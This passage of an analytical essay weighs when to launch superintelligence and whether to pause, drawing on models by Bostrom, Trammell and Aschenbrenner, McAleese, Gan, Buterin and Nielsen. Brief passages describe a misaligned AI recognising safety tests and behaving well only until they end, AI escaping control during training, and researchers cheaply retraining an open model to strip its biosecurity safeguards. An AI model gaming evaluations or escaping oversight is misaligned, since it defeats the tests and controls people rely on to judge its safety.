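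Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing explains part of the horror, but it supports his case less than it seems to. Allowing a technology to go ahead may be different from holding a lottery, but the people who switch on a superintelligence do more than allow it. The comparison with surgery is weakest here, because a patient accepts the risk of an operation for himself, while whoever launches a superintelligence also accepts the risk for eight billion other people.

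## How speed and pauses change the total risk

In the timing models so far, the harm from waiting is that people grow old and die. Waiting can also endanger humanity as a whole, since a nuclear war or an engineered plague might end civilisation before anyone launches a superintelligence. So even someone willing to give up their own chance of a longer life has to ask when waiting stops making humanity safer.

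### Danger that builds up and danger that comes once

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of existential risk. State risk accumulates while the world stays in a given condition, as the risk of an asteroid strike does. Transition risk, which he called step risk, comes from making a particular change, and people incur it once, however long they wait. Delay adds to state risk but gives people time to reduce transition risk.

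Suppose that launching a superintelligence today carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Meanwhile, the world faces a background danger from everything else, which a successful launch would end. The table shows the total risk for two levels of background danger. The lower level is the rate Stern used.

| Wait | Risk at launch | Total risk if background danger is 0.1% a year | Total risk if it is 1% a year |
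|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 years | 7.0% | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| 20 years | 2.4% | 4.4% | 20.2% |
| 30 years | 0.8% | 3.8% | 26.7% |
| 50 years | 0.1% | 5.0% | 39.6% |
| 100 years | almost none | 9.5% | 63.4% |

The best wait is about 29 years at the lower level of background danger and about 8 years at the higher level. At the higher level, waiting 20 years leaves humanity slightly worse off than launching immediately, even though the launch itself becomes eight times safer.

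In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom summarises a 2021 model by Binder. Its general rule is that waiting lowers the total risk as long as the yearly proportional increase in the chance of a successful launch is greater than the yearly background danger. In the example, the first year of work raises that chance from 80 to 82 per cent, a proportional increase of 2.5 per cent, so waiting lowers the total risk if the background danger is below 2.5 per cent a year. If λ is the background danger and r is the rate at which safety work removes the remaining risk, the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to λ/(λ + r).

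This is almost the same as Bostrom's rule for people now alive, but it uses the yearly chance of extinction instead of the yearly death rate. If progress cuts the risk of launching by 10 per cent a year and the background chance of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, someone who cares only about humanity's survival should launch when the risk is about 1 per cent. Bostrom's figure for people who care only about their own life expectancy was 18.6 per cent.

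In Binder's model, all that matters is whether humanity reaches safety, so centuries of ordinary life along the way have no value. This leads to strange advice in extreme cases. If the background danger never falls, humanity is certain to die out eventually, so under the model a launch with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success is better than never launching. But if that danger is 0.1 per cent a year, humanity could expect another thousand years without a launch, and anyone who values those years would refuse the gamble.

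A government that fears for its own survival may tolerate more risk than humanity should. If it puts the yearly chance of its own destruction at 1 per cent, it will launch at a risk of nearly 9 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Publishing a new safety technique can lead such a government to launch earlier but at a lower risk. If the technique immediately cuts the risk from 12 per cent to 7 per cent, the government launches at 7 per cent. Without the technique, it would have waited about three years and launched at nearly 9 per cent. The technique does harm only if someone more patient would otherwise have launched first.

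### How dangerous the wait is

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, estimated the background danger, or state risk, from the probabilities in Ord's *The Precipice*. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe per century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. Natural pandemics and other natural disasters add very little, so the total is about 0.003 per cent a year. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower this by one percentage point. A year's delay would then remove about three hundred times as much risk as it added, and humanity could wait a thousand years without accumulating much state risk.

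However, most of the danger on Ord's list apart from AI comes from technologies that don't exist yet. He gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, unforeseen human-made dangers another 1 in 30, and other human-made dangers 1 in 50. Together these come to about 8 per cent, close to his 10 per cent for AI. McAleese treats them as further transitions that a friendly superintelligence could guide humanity through, so the order matters. If the other technologies come first, humanity faces an 8 per cent risk and then a 10 per cent risk, or about 17 per cent in all. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, humanity faces only the 10 per cent. But hurrying leaves less time for safety research. If each lost year adds one percentage point to the AI risk, bringing the launch forward by more than about seven years cancels the advantage.

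Ord's 8 per cent, spread over the rest of the century, is about a tenth of a percentage point a year. McAleese expects an average year of safety research to reduce risk by one point, ten times as much. The danger from other technologies therefore justifies haste only if it is concentrated in the next few years, or if safety research is far less productive than he supposed. Either could be true. His figure is a guess, equivalent to supposing that the problem would take about fifty years to solve, and he calls it very uncertain. He concludes that another year of delay might well still help, but that a delay of centuries probably would not.

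### Whether faster progress shortens the danger

Delay looks much worse if technological progress is itself what removes the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, develop the model by Aschenbrenner that Thorstad had criticised. They start with a world in which the danger in any year depends only on how advanced technology is. Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the yearly danger at that level. Total risk is the danger at each level multiplied by the time humanity spends there, added up over all levels:

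X = ∫ δ(A) × (1/speed at A) dA,

and the chance of surviving for good is e^(−X).

Moving through a range of technology levels twice as fast halves the total risk humanity faces there. This is true even if the next levels are more dangerous than the present one, because humanity will have to pass through them anyway. Staying at one level forever would eventually be fatal, since any constant danger adds up without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returned the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly danger might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

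A temporary burst of speed therefore never raises the total risk in this model. If technology eventually makes the world safe enough for long-term survival, the burst brings that future closer. If it never does, extinction is certain with or without the burst.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that danger may well rise with technology at first and then fall, because richer societies spend more on safety. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve. In their model, it leads to lasting safety only if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is above 1. In their illustration, the danger is now 0.1 per cent a year and starts to fall after about 25 years, and the chance of surviving for good is 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

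McAleese guesses that losing ten years of safety research would raise the risk from superintelligence by ten percentage points. The two figures are rough and come from different models, but on these numbers, rushing to superintelligence would add far more risk than it removed unless safety research sped up too.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their result requires all technologies to speed up together. They give a counterexample in which safety measures improve with time, whatever the state of technology. Humanity may then survive if technology advances slowly enough for the measures to keep up, but extinction becomes certain if it advances too fast. AI resembles the counterexample if safety depends on laws, institutions and experiments that take a fixed number of years, and the main model if AI speeds up safety work as much as all other work. Much of the argument about pausing depends on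 which case is closer to the truth, and that can't be determined from growth theory.

The result also changes when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. In conference slides with the same title as the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) let danger depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, every risky experiment carries a fixed danger, so doing the experiments sooner doesn't directly change the total risk. If ζ is above 1, running many experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another, so speed directly raises the total risk, although a better response from policymakers may offset this.

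Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025, December version) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". They also accept, in a passage quoted in 2PM's business blog post *Strategy* (2026), that there may be a limit to how fast growth should be when faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous. Both points concern the long-run growth of technology in general, so a world that paused one technology for two years and let the rest advance could still be growing at close to the rate that minimises risk.

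Their 2024 paper assumes that a planner chooses the best trade-off between consumption and safety. They say faster progress typically raises risk only if policy fails badly or if speed is dangerous in itself. A race between AI companies could meet both conditions. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms race even when reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, provided the market is above a critical size. No planner would choose that outcome, and an argument for speed that relies on wise regulation does not apply where such regulation is missing.

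### Why the best pause may come near the end

In Bostrom's basic timing model, safety work removes the same fraction of the remaining risk every year, but he thinks a constant rate is unlikely. Until an AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and cannot be sure which of their methods will carry over. Once developers have a deployable system, researchers can run it under controlled conditions, study how it fails and use it to help with safety research. He expects a burst of progress at that point, which he calls a "safety windfall", and then diminishing returns as the easier problems run out.

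The stages in the table are his, but the rates and exact lengths are round numbers made up for illustration.

| Stage | Length | Share of risk removed per year | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | 5 years | 5% | 40%, down from 52% |
| Very fast progress | 4 months | 70% | 27% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 30% | 19% |
| Back to the earlier pace | 5 years | 5% | 14.5% |
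| Very slow progress | no limit | 1% | falls slowly |

On Bostrom's basic assumptions, the best pause for people now alive would last sixteen months, ending when the fast progress does. Another year would lower the risk by just under one percentage point. But 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, and a launch would have saved about four-fifths of them, so the loss would be about two percentage points, roughly twice the gain.

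Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", where the slow part is the pause to study the system once it exists. He advises developers to move quickly before then because as many people die in a year spent waiting for the system as in a year spent studying it, but the year of waiting improves safety much less. In one of his results, where AGI would otherwise take five years, the best plan is to speed up development and launch after 1.3 years.

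Both parts of the advice depend on the death rate Bostrom assumes, which is about three times the real one. At a rate of 1 per cent, another year of waiting would lose only about 0.8 points, less than it gained, and the pause in the example should last about four years longer. Hurrying would also stop being worthwhile. Suppose developers could skip the first five years in the table, raising the risk after the sixteen-month pause from 19 to 24 per cent. Leaving out deaths during the pause, someone now alive would then have a 76 per cent chance of reaching a good outcome. If developers did not skip those years, the chance would be 72 per cent at Bostrom's death rate but 77 per cent at the lower one.

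"Swift to harbor" is advice for people who hope to live to see the better future. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would plan very differently for the same burst. With a background danger of 0.1 per cent a year, the best pause for that person in this example lasts about 53 years.

Conditions could also change during a pause. Bostrom thinks that systems just short of AGI would at first be more likely to raise death rates than lower them, because they could help people make weapons or start wars, while new medicines take years to test and distribute. Higher death rates would be a reason for a shorter pause. But if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, existing people would lose less from a fifty-year wait than they would now from a ten-year wait.

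### Tests instead of a date

A planned launch date makes sense only if people know in advance how dangerous the system will be. Bostrom drops this assumption in a further model. When AGI first becomes available, its risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, which averages 50 per cent. Developers test the system each time safety work has cut its risk by another fifth. A system whose risk is 30 per cent when tested has a 30 per cent chance of failing.

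By the first test, safety work has brought the average down to 40 per cent. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities on evidence, passing the test lowers it to 24 per cent and failing raises it to 64 per cent. Passing a second test brings it to about 13 per cent, compared with 32 per cent if developers had done the same safety work without testing.

The best plan is then to set a rule for responding to test results rather than a fixed launch date. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing tests and continue working on it if it keeps failing. In most of Bostrom's cases this leads to a short delay, and testing improves the expected outcome because the launch comes sooner in some cases and is safer in others. He notes that such tests can identify a terrible system but can hardly distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, and that they are worthless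 if the people in charge will launch regardless of the results.

The model also assumes that dangerous systems fail tests in proportion to how dangerous they are. A capable system with bad goals might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. If the most dangerous systems were also the best at passing, a run of passes would be weak evidence that a system was safe to launch.

### Learning from use

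Bostrom expects researchers to learn most by studying a finished system before its release, but Barnett thinks technologies rarely become safe in laboratories. He argues that planes, cars, lifts, electrical wiring and anaesthesia became safer because large numbers of people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it in the next version. He thinks a pause would mostly interrupt this process. In his view, language models have followed the same path, with each generation better at doing what users want and at keeping to its safety guidelines.

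Trial and error works only if people survive the failures. Investigators can examine the wreckage of a crashed plane and engineers can change the design, but nobody would be left to try again after a failure that killed everyone. Bostrom set existential risks apart from ordinary disasters in 2002 for this reason. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a hastily built superintelligence to kill everyone, so they think haste would not deliver the benefits at all. They call "now or never" a false dichotomy because people could take the time to do the job properly and build superintelligence later.

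Barnett also says he knows of no case in history where general caution about a momentous change clearly proved right, and asks whether Britain should have industrialised more slowly. No such case could exist for extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

His approach is sound for systems too weak to do irreparable harm, and it would be foolish to ignore what millions of users learn about them. But those lessons help with a superintelligence only if it fails in similar ways. Good behaviour in ordinary conversations is weak evidence of how a system will behave when it can act for months without supervision and could win a conflict with its makers.

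Learning from use takes time as well. Barnett argues that society learns to handle a technology as it spreads, and a reader asked him why he then wants AI to go faster, since rapid change is harder to adapt to. The objection is a good one, because people would learn more from a system they used for two years before its successor arrived than from one they used for three months. If Barnett is right about how technologies become safe, that is a reason to release AI early and in small steps, which is different from building the most powerful systems as soon as possible. It also counts against Bostrom's advice to hurry before AGI exists, since haste would shorten the time in which people can make survivable mistakes.

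### What to do with the extra time

A pause does not by itself reduce the total risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outdoes top human experts at almost everything, which lasts eighteen months at full speed. In the model, operating each system carries state risk, and training a stronger one carries transition risk. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, so it adds state risk and leaves the transition risk unchanged. A pause in which the company uses all its computers to serve customers also adds state risk, and nobody learns how to make the next system safer.

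Gan would prefer the company to put all its computing power into safety research first, and then do the development it would otherwise have done at full speed. This works because the company's computing power quadruples in a year. If it starts a year late, it can match its original progress with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use some of the rest to continue safety research.

Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the risk below about 1 per cent a month and to delay no advance by more than a year. Without further safety work, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. With all computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and together they take about 17 months. The company has 30 months for all its work, so the regulator can keep both promises only if safety research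 is at least 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. His plan needs somewhat more than that. At the lowest productivity at which the plan works, customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' service, and the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed on his standard assumptions.

Those figures are uncertain, because the 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and, as Gan says, nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The calculation is more useful for showing that advocates of a one-year pause have to believe a year of concentrated research can make these systems many times safer.

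Gan and Bostrom also differ about when to pause. Gan agrees that later research may be more productive, but points out that waiting for it leaves people unprotected. Bostrom recommends hurrying towards AGI partly because, in his models, the AI poses no danger until someone launches it. If a system could escape or do serious harm during training or testing, some of the pause would have to come earlier.

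### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or the campaign for one, could do harm. Most fall into four groups.

First, the dangerous work may move to less careful companies, less cooperative states, or secret programmes run by governments that have signed a treaty. An exemption for national security would shift it to the military, where outsiders have less oversight. Badly drafted rules could also keep safety staff busy with paperwork while the dangerous work went on as before.

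The second group concerns what happens during the pause. The world stays exposed to existing AI and to every other danger that better AI might have reduced. A recession could make people more hostile to one another. Chips and algorithms may also keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. McAleese fears that cheap hardware would let many small groups without safety teams build a superintelligence. Gan's plan relies on growing computing power, but it works only if someone can hold the company to its original pace after the pause.

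Some of the damage would be political. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need one. If campaigners predict a disaster that doesn't happen, fewer people will believe the next warning. A bitter campaign could radicalise some supporters, drive AI companies to play down the risks and convince rival governments that the technology is worth racing for. Bostrom acknowledges that a failed campaign could also do good, for instance by making governments more willing to fund safety research.

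Finally, a pause might never end. The system for enforcing it could become a tool of oppression, or people could keep putting off the launch. If those in charge are always healthy and not very old, each generation of them may have its own reasons to wait a few more decades. A permanent pause would itself be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

He gives no probabilities for these, so we can't conclude from the list that a pause would do more harm than good. But the remedies conflict, because preventing dangerous work from moving elsewhere takes strict worldwide enforcement, and a strict worldwide ban is the kind most likely to become permanent.

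This is why Bostrom prefers that a leading company use its own head start to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it, and it ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but brings more risk of bureaucracy, military control and delay beyond what safety requires. An international ban with good inspections could deal with some of those problems, but if it outlasted its purpose, development could not continue anywhere. He also sees a more modest option if the United States and China were about level, in which both would suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

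A leader's head start allows only a short pause. In 2026, Bostrom thought it was unclear which company was ahead and that any lead was a few months. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project puts the leading country's lead at four to eight months and thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. In the illustration above, four months would cover only the stage of very fast progress, and even a full year would end before the burst did.

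## Which research to put first

A company that can pause for only a few months will have to rely mostly on safety research that already exists. People now alive would lose less by waiting longer for safer superintelligence if other kinds of research lowered the annual death rate or enabled doctors to preserve the dying until someone can revive them.

Much research serves both survival and the transhumanist hope. Better vaccines protect civilisation and lengthen lives, and work that makes superintelligence safer also raises the chance that people now alive will enjoy its benefits. But in some fields the same knowledge is both useful and dangerous. *Which Future?*, by the scientist Michael Nielsen (2026), gives the example of gene therapy. Doctors who use viruses to carry genes into a patient need viruses that can infect people and evade their immune systems, and anyone who learns to design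 such viruses also learns something about designing a pandemic. Funders of such work have to decide which research should come first.

### The order in which technologies arrive

In 2002, Bostrom proposed a general rule for such choices, which he called differential technological development. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. He thought nobody could perfectly enforce a ban on a technology with large commercial value, at least if it needed no rare materials or big factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since a few violations do limited harm, but a single violation of a ban on nanomachines that copy themselves in the wild could wipe out humanity. People can still influence how fast each technology develops, and so which comes first.

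In biotechnology, Bostrom would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delay biological weapons as long as possible. Work that helps attack and defence equally is neutral for security, unless a responsible country does it and gains a lead over its enemies.

It is hard to decide which technologies are protective, because the same technology can reduce risk or increase it depending on who uses it. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies that reduce many risks at once included superintelligence, intelligence augmentation, information technology and surveillance. By 2013 he was also warning that constant surveillance might make a bad world government impossible to overthrow.

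Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, has tried to deal with that problem. Fortune (2023) describes his essay *My techno-optimism* as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin's alternative is defensive accelerationism, or "d/acc", in which the d also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. Its supporters want to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, provided these do not require people to give more power to a central authority.

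Buterin (2025) explains the idea in *d/acc* by removing one part at a time. If people speed up technology without favouring defence, they face constant danger of catastrophe, or of a protector who stays in charge permanently. If they favour defence but rely on central control, the central authority may itself be the danger. His example is the World Health Organization, which he says took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. If they favour defence but try to stop progress, they lose the benefits of growth, and whoever cheats gets ahead. He grants that slowing down can work for a time, as it has so far with the spread of nuclear weapons.

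He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades within two months without anyone having to trust a government to lock down a city. Buildings filter their air, pocket devices detect the virus, and only about 60 per cent of people need to follow simple advice about masks and staying at home.

Buterin also argues that the tools people need to survive are often the ones they need to thrive. The event page for Buterin's talk *The d/acc Vision* (2024) lists longevity and neurotechnology beside defence against disease. The overlap is obvious for clean air but more speculative for ageing, where Buterin draws a large conclusion from a tentative finding. Buterin mentions signs that viruses lingering in the body may contribute to Alzheimer's disease, and suggests that, if so, clearing them may be key to solving ageing.

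The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who expect AGI in about three years and superintelligence three years later. On that schedule nobody could build all these defences in time, so defensive acceleration would also need governments to slow the dangerous work. Buterin would start with legal liability for those who use, deploy or develop AI, and perhaps for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. One version would put a chip in industrial AI hardware that stops it unless three international bodies all approve its use every week, which would give those central bodies a great deal of power.

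### Ending ageing first

The person-affecting case for hurrying would be much weaker if medicine could keep people alive while safety research continued. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives the example of a firm forecast that age-related decline will slow by 90 per cent within five years. He says that waiting fifty years, until safety work had reduced the risk to a minimum, would then carry the same danger of death as waiting less than ten years does now. He appears to be adding five years at today's death rate to forty-five at a tenth of it, which is equivalent to nine and a half years at today's rate.

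This treats slower ageing as if it were a lower death rate, and for old people the difference is large. A healthy 20-year-old who hardly aged would keep a death rate of around 0.07 per cent a year and have about a 97 per cent chance of living through the fifty years. But roughly one in twenty 80-year-olds in rich countries dies each year, and even if that rate never rose, only about one in thirteen would survive the fifty years. Bostrom's bargain is therefore good for old people only if the treatment reverses ageing rather than only slowing it.

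Even a complete cure would not make everyone willing to wait. The table applies Bostrom's basic timing model to a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, and assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. The last column assumes that everyone's death rate drops immediately to 1 in 1,400 a year, the rate he expects superintelligence to bring.

| Yearly discount on later life | Best wait at the death rate Bostrom assumes | Best wait if ageing has already ended |
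|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 years | 47 years |
| 1.5% | 7.7 years | 19 years |
| 3% | 6.7 years | 14 years |

People who discount the future want the better life soon, whether or not they are dying. Bostrom found much the same in his more detailed model. At a 3 per cent discount rate, a cure for ageing lengthened the best pause, but not dramatically, partly because most of the safety gains came early in the pause. At 1.5 per cent the best pause was longer, especially when the system remained very dangerous after the early gains. If life were no better after the launch, people who had already stopped ageing would gain nothing from launching, however small the risk.

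*Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, argues that people who count only existing lives should fear existential risk again once specific technologies offer even a modest chance of greatly extending life. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a 20 per cent chance of a cure lowered the launch-or-never limit from 97 to 78 per cent.

In 2026 Bostrom still treated such a cure as hypothetical. He thought it more plausible if AGI is several decades away, because specialised AI or ordinary medical research might produce one first. Unfortunately, the people who most need a way to make waiting less harmful are those who expect superintelligence within a few years. A cure also improves safety only if somebody then waits, and a company racing a rival has much the same reasons to hurry however long people live.

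### Preserving the brains of the dying

Brain preservation requires less of present-day medicine than a cure for ageing, because a later superintelligence would do the hardest part, revival. Doctors today would only have to preserve whatever in the brain makes someone the person they are. But nobody knows exactly what that is, and nobody has yet revived a preserved human brain. The plan also requires a storage company that lasts for decades, a transition that goes well, and someone in charge afterwards who wants to revive the people in storage.

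The benefit depends heavily on the odds of revival. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait for existing people is 9.4 years. If doctors preserved everyone who died during the wait, and each had a 50 per cent chance of revival after a successful launch, the best wait would be about 17 years. With a 10 per cent chance of revival, it would be about 10.5 years.

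In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) lists cryonic preservation among the things people have imagined but not yet made. He believes cryonics would progress dramatically faster if it attracted as much money, talent and conviction as AGI does. He may be right about the science, but the calculation above also assumed that everyone takes part. Hardly anyone has signed up so far, and people who never do will lose as much from waiting as they would without cryonics.

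### Making people cleverer first

Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that bans advanced AI indefinitely, but they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. According to Bostrom's paper, they suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses should first help the world prepare for it. If making a superintelligence safe is too hard for people as they are, this might be the only one of the four proposals that leads to a solution. In 2002 Bostrom also saw a strong initial case for enhancing intelligence as vigorously as possible, because cleverer people could reduce many dangers at once.

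The proposal assumes that genetic engineering can produce much greater intelligence, that the ban will hold while the children grow up, and that they will choose to work on safety. Nobody has yet engineered a child to be more intelligent, which is the plan's first step. Even if someone managed it next year, the children would need perhaps twenty-five years to grow up and train, and at present death rates about 1.5 billion people would die in that time. That is nearly a fifth of everyone alive, so someone who counts only existing people and expects superintelligence to end ageing should accept the wait only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by nearly twenty percentage points. Yudkowsky, who thinks catastrophe almost certain, could easily accept the wait on that basis, but someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent could not, because waiting could lower it by ten points at most.

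Others would enhance adults through brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals directly between a brain and a machine. Buterin suggests building AI as a tool today, then linking people and AI more and more tightly until superintelligence is a combination of the two. In 2025 he pointed to open-source imaging tools that might be useful for such interfaces, but these are far from enough to merge people with a superintelligence.

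Nielsen objects that enhancement addresses only one danger. People who could compete with an AI might prevent it from taking over, but they could also discover new ways to destroy civilisation, and the danger from a powerful mind does not depend on whether it is biological or artificial. A company or regulator that controlled the interfaces might also gain dictatorial power over what people think. This is a good objection to the idea that greater intelligence in itself protects us. It has less force against enhancing a small team to work on a single problem, though the team would have to stay small.

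*Superintelligence 27* summarises Bostrom's doubts about copying human brains into computers before building superintelligence, which might seem safer still because the copies could inherit human values. Researchers who try to copy brains may learn just enough to build a brain-like AI instead, and copies good enough to do economically useful work might still lack human values. Even if the copying went well, someone might later build superintelligence anyway, so humanity would face two dangerous transitions. If, for example, superintelligence carries a 20 per cent risk when it comes first and brain copying carries an 8 per cent risk, copying brains first lowers the total risk only if the copies can bring the later risk below about 13 per cent.

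### Narrow AI in place of general agents

A reader commenting on Barnett's essay against delay proposed a way to get the benefits of AI without most of the danger. The reader wrote that AI's main contributions to science so far have come from tools such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Since these tools are distinct from the language models that worry people, the reader argued, developers could speed up work on the tools and slow work on the language models.

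Barnett replied that medicine needs new industries as well as better software. He argued that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have made MRI scanners widespread, because they also needed industries such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He expects AlphaFold to do much less for human health than general agents that can replace workers in many jobs. He also argued that these agents are dangerous for the same reason they are useful, so nobody can separate the danger from the usefulness.

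AlphaFold helps biologists and cannot make plans or seize power, so some useful AI is free of the danger that worries people like Yudkowsky. But Barnett claimed only that narrow tools would deliver far less, not that they are worthless, and one successful program does not refute that.

Barnett's MRI example is more convincing for machines than for drugs. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen notes that many of the best-selling drugs are proteins that people have partly designed. Their makers already have factories, so a better design program could lead to new medicines without a new industry. AI did not design the current drugs, though Nielsen expects that to change. Curing ageing may need far more than new proteins, in which case Barnett would be right about the hardest problem. But narrow AI could change the decision without matching general agents, since even a one-in-five chance of a cure would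 give people now alive a strong reason to wait.

The greater difficulty for the reader's proposal is that narrow tools can be dangerous too. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2, a model of DNA, on sequences from about 128,000 genomes. For safety, its developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and the model did extremely badly when prompted for viruses that infect people. But they also released the model and its training code, and Nielsen thinks others could almost certainly restore what was left out by training it further. Companies that develop gene therapies have good commercial reasons to do so. He argues more generally that any deep understanding of biology can be used for good or bad ends.

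Narrow AI therefore makes a machine takeover less likely but does little to prevent an engineered plague. It is also still limited. Nielsen reported in early 2026 that protein models were becoming useful for design despite significant limits, that virus design lagged behind, and that biologists disagreed about whether such models would live up to the hype.

Choosing narrow AI also means holding back general agents, which are probably worth much more money, so Bostrom's 2002 warning about technologies with large commercial potential applies. Buterin hopes liability would help, because users who had to pay for the harm their AI did would rather use tools that follow their instructions than agents that act alone. But he concedes that safety laws usually exempt the military, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

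### Safety that the market does not supply

Nielsen asks which kinds of safety people will pay for without being told to. Markets supply safety well when a danger is immediate and buyers can see it. Passengers avoid airlines that crash, and the death rate per passenger has fallen about fiftyfold in fifty years. Nielsen asked a senior airline safety manager what single change he would make. The manager said he would turn the seats to face backwards, which would be very slightly safer, but passengers hate it.

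Markets do badly when harm is slow, hard to see, or falls on someone else. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers replaced it with chemicals called CFCs. That removed the danger to customers but damaged the ozone layer, which no customer would notice. Ending their use took decades of research and an international treaty. Du Pont, the largest CFC manufacturer, supported the treaty, having begun looking for substitutes more than ten years earlier and standing to profit from them. Research on a safer alternative made the ban easier to agree on, which is perhaps the best argument for starting such research early.

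Nielsen thinks AI companies are repeating the first half of this story. They work hard to make their systems obedient and polite because customers want that. He believes nearly all of this work also serves their commercial goals and speeds up AI. It does much less about the dangerous knowledge that powerful systems will uncover, since others can remove the safeguards or build systems without them. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open language model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

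Nielsen compares safe AI to safe matches. Societies prevent fires with better materials, alarms, inspections and building codes, not by redesigning matches so that they can't burn a house down. By 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. Nielsen wants similar protection against engineered diseases, such as much cleaner air in buildings, or encrypted screening of synthetic DNA orders that keeps customers' data private. He calls his approach "coceleration", meaning that safety and technical ability should speed up together.

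The comparison works well for misuse, because most fires are small and a city survives them while it improves its rules. It works less well for a superintelligence that escapes control, because that could kill everyone. Nielsen treats loss of control as one case of a wider problem, but if it happens first, making the first superintelligence safe matters more than anything else on his list. Even then, he may be right about where companies will fall short. Customers can tell whether an AI is helpful today, but not whether it would still obey once it could do otherwise, so companies earn less from research on whether it would.

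He argues that governments and donors should prioritise safety work that companies have little reason to fund. He would also explore a tax on dangerous AI, though he doubts that anyone could set it accurately. Official US estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide ranged from under $10 to over $200 under three successive presidents, and the damage an AI might do is far harder to price. He admits that nobody is close to a complete programme.

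### What spending shows about priorities

According to Nielsen, the pursuit of AGI had mobilised tens of billions of dollars by late 2024. This figure is rough, and he does not say what it includes. A data centre can both train new models and serve customers, so only part of its cost is spending on new capabilities.

Such a figure is also hard to compare with budgets for AI safety and longevity research, because those categories are hard to define. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests is safety work, but it also improves the product, so a company could report a growing safety budget while funding only work it would have funded anyway. A drug for Alzheimer's disease might count as longevity research or as ordinary medicine. Defensive technology is just as hard to measure. In *The d/acc Ecosystem*, Owocki (2026) supports Buterin's programme but says it still needs a map of the field,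 a way to identify projects that actually reduce harm, and funding for them.

Even accurate totals would not show what people value most. Investors fund AI because they expect a profit, and someone who invests in a chatbot company may care more about their children's survival than about its products. The totals also would not show where the next pound would do the most good. A small budget may mean that a field still has cheap, useful work to do, or that nobody has found anything worth funding. Either could be true of research on AI safety or brain preservation.

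Funding also depends on what people believe is coming. Nielsen thinks shared belief in AGI currently does more than anything else to speed it up, and that AGI would probably arrive considerably later if it became as unpopular as the Vietnam War was in its later years.

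## Whether to campaign on hope or on warning

Funding and laws depend on what people believe is coming, so anyone who campaigns for either has to decide how to describe the future. A transhumanist can talk about the long and happy lives that superintelligence might bring, or about the chance that it kills everyone. People will want to speed up development if they remember only the promise, and may want to stop it for good if they remember only the danger.

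### Three ways to make the case

Max More stressed the promise. In his 2023 essay *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*, he asked readers to consider what humanity would lose by holding back, and argued that the danger was smaller than the loudest warnings suggested. He borrowed from the writer Rohit Krishnan a list of eight conditions an AI would have to meet to cause a catastrophe: it would have to be truly intelligent, act on its own initiative, be able to affect the world, escape control, be the only one of its kind, hold alien values, improve itself and deceive people. If all eight must hold, the chance of catastrophe is the product of eight probabilities.

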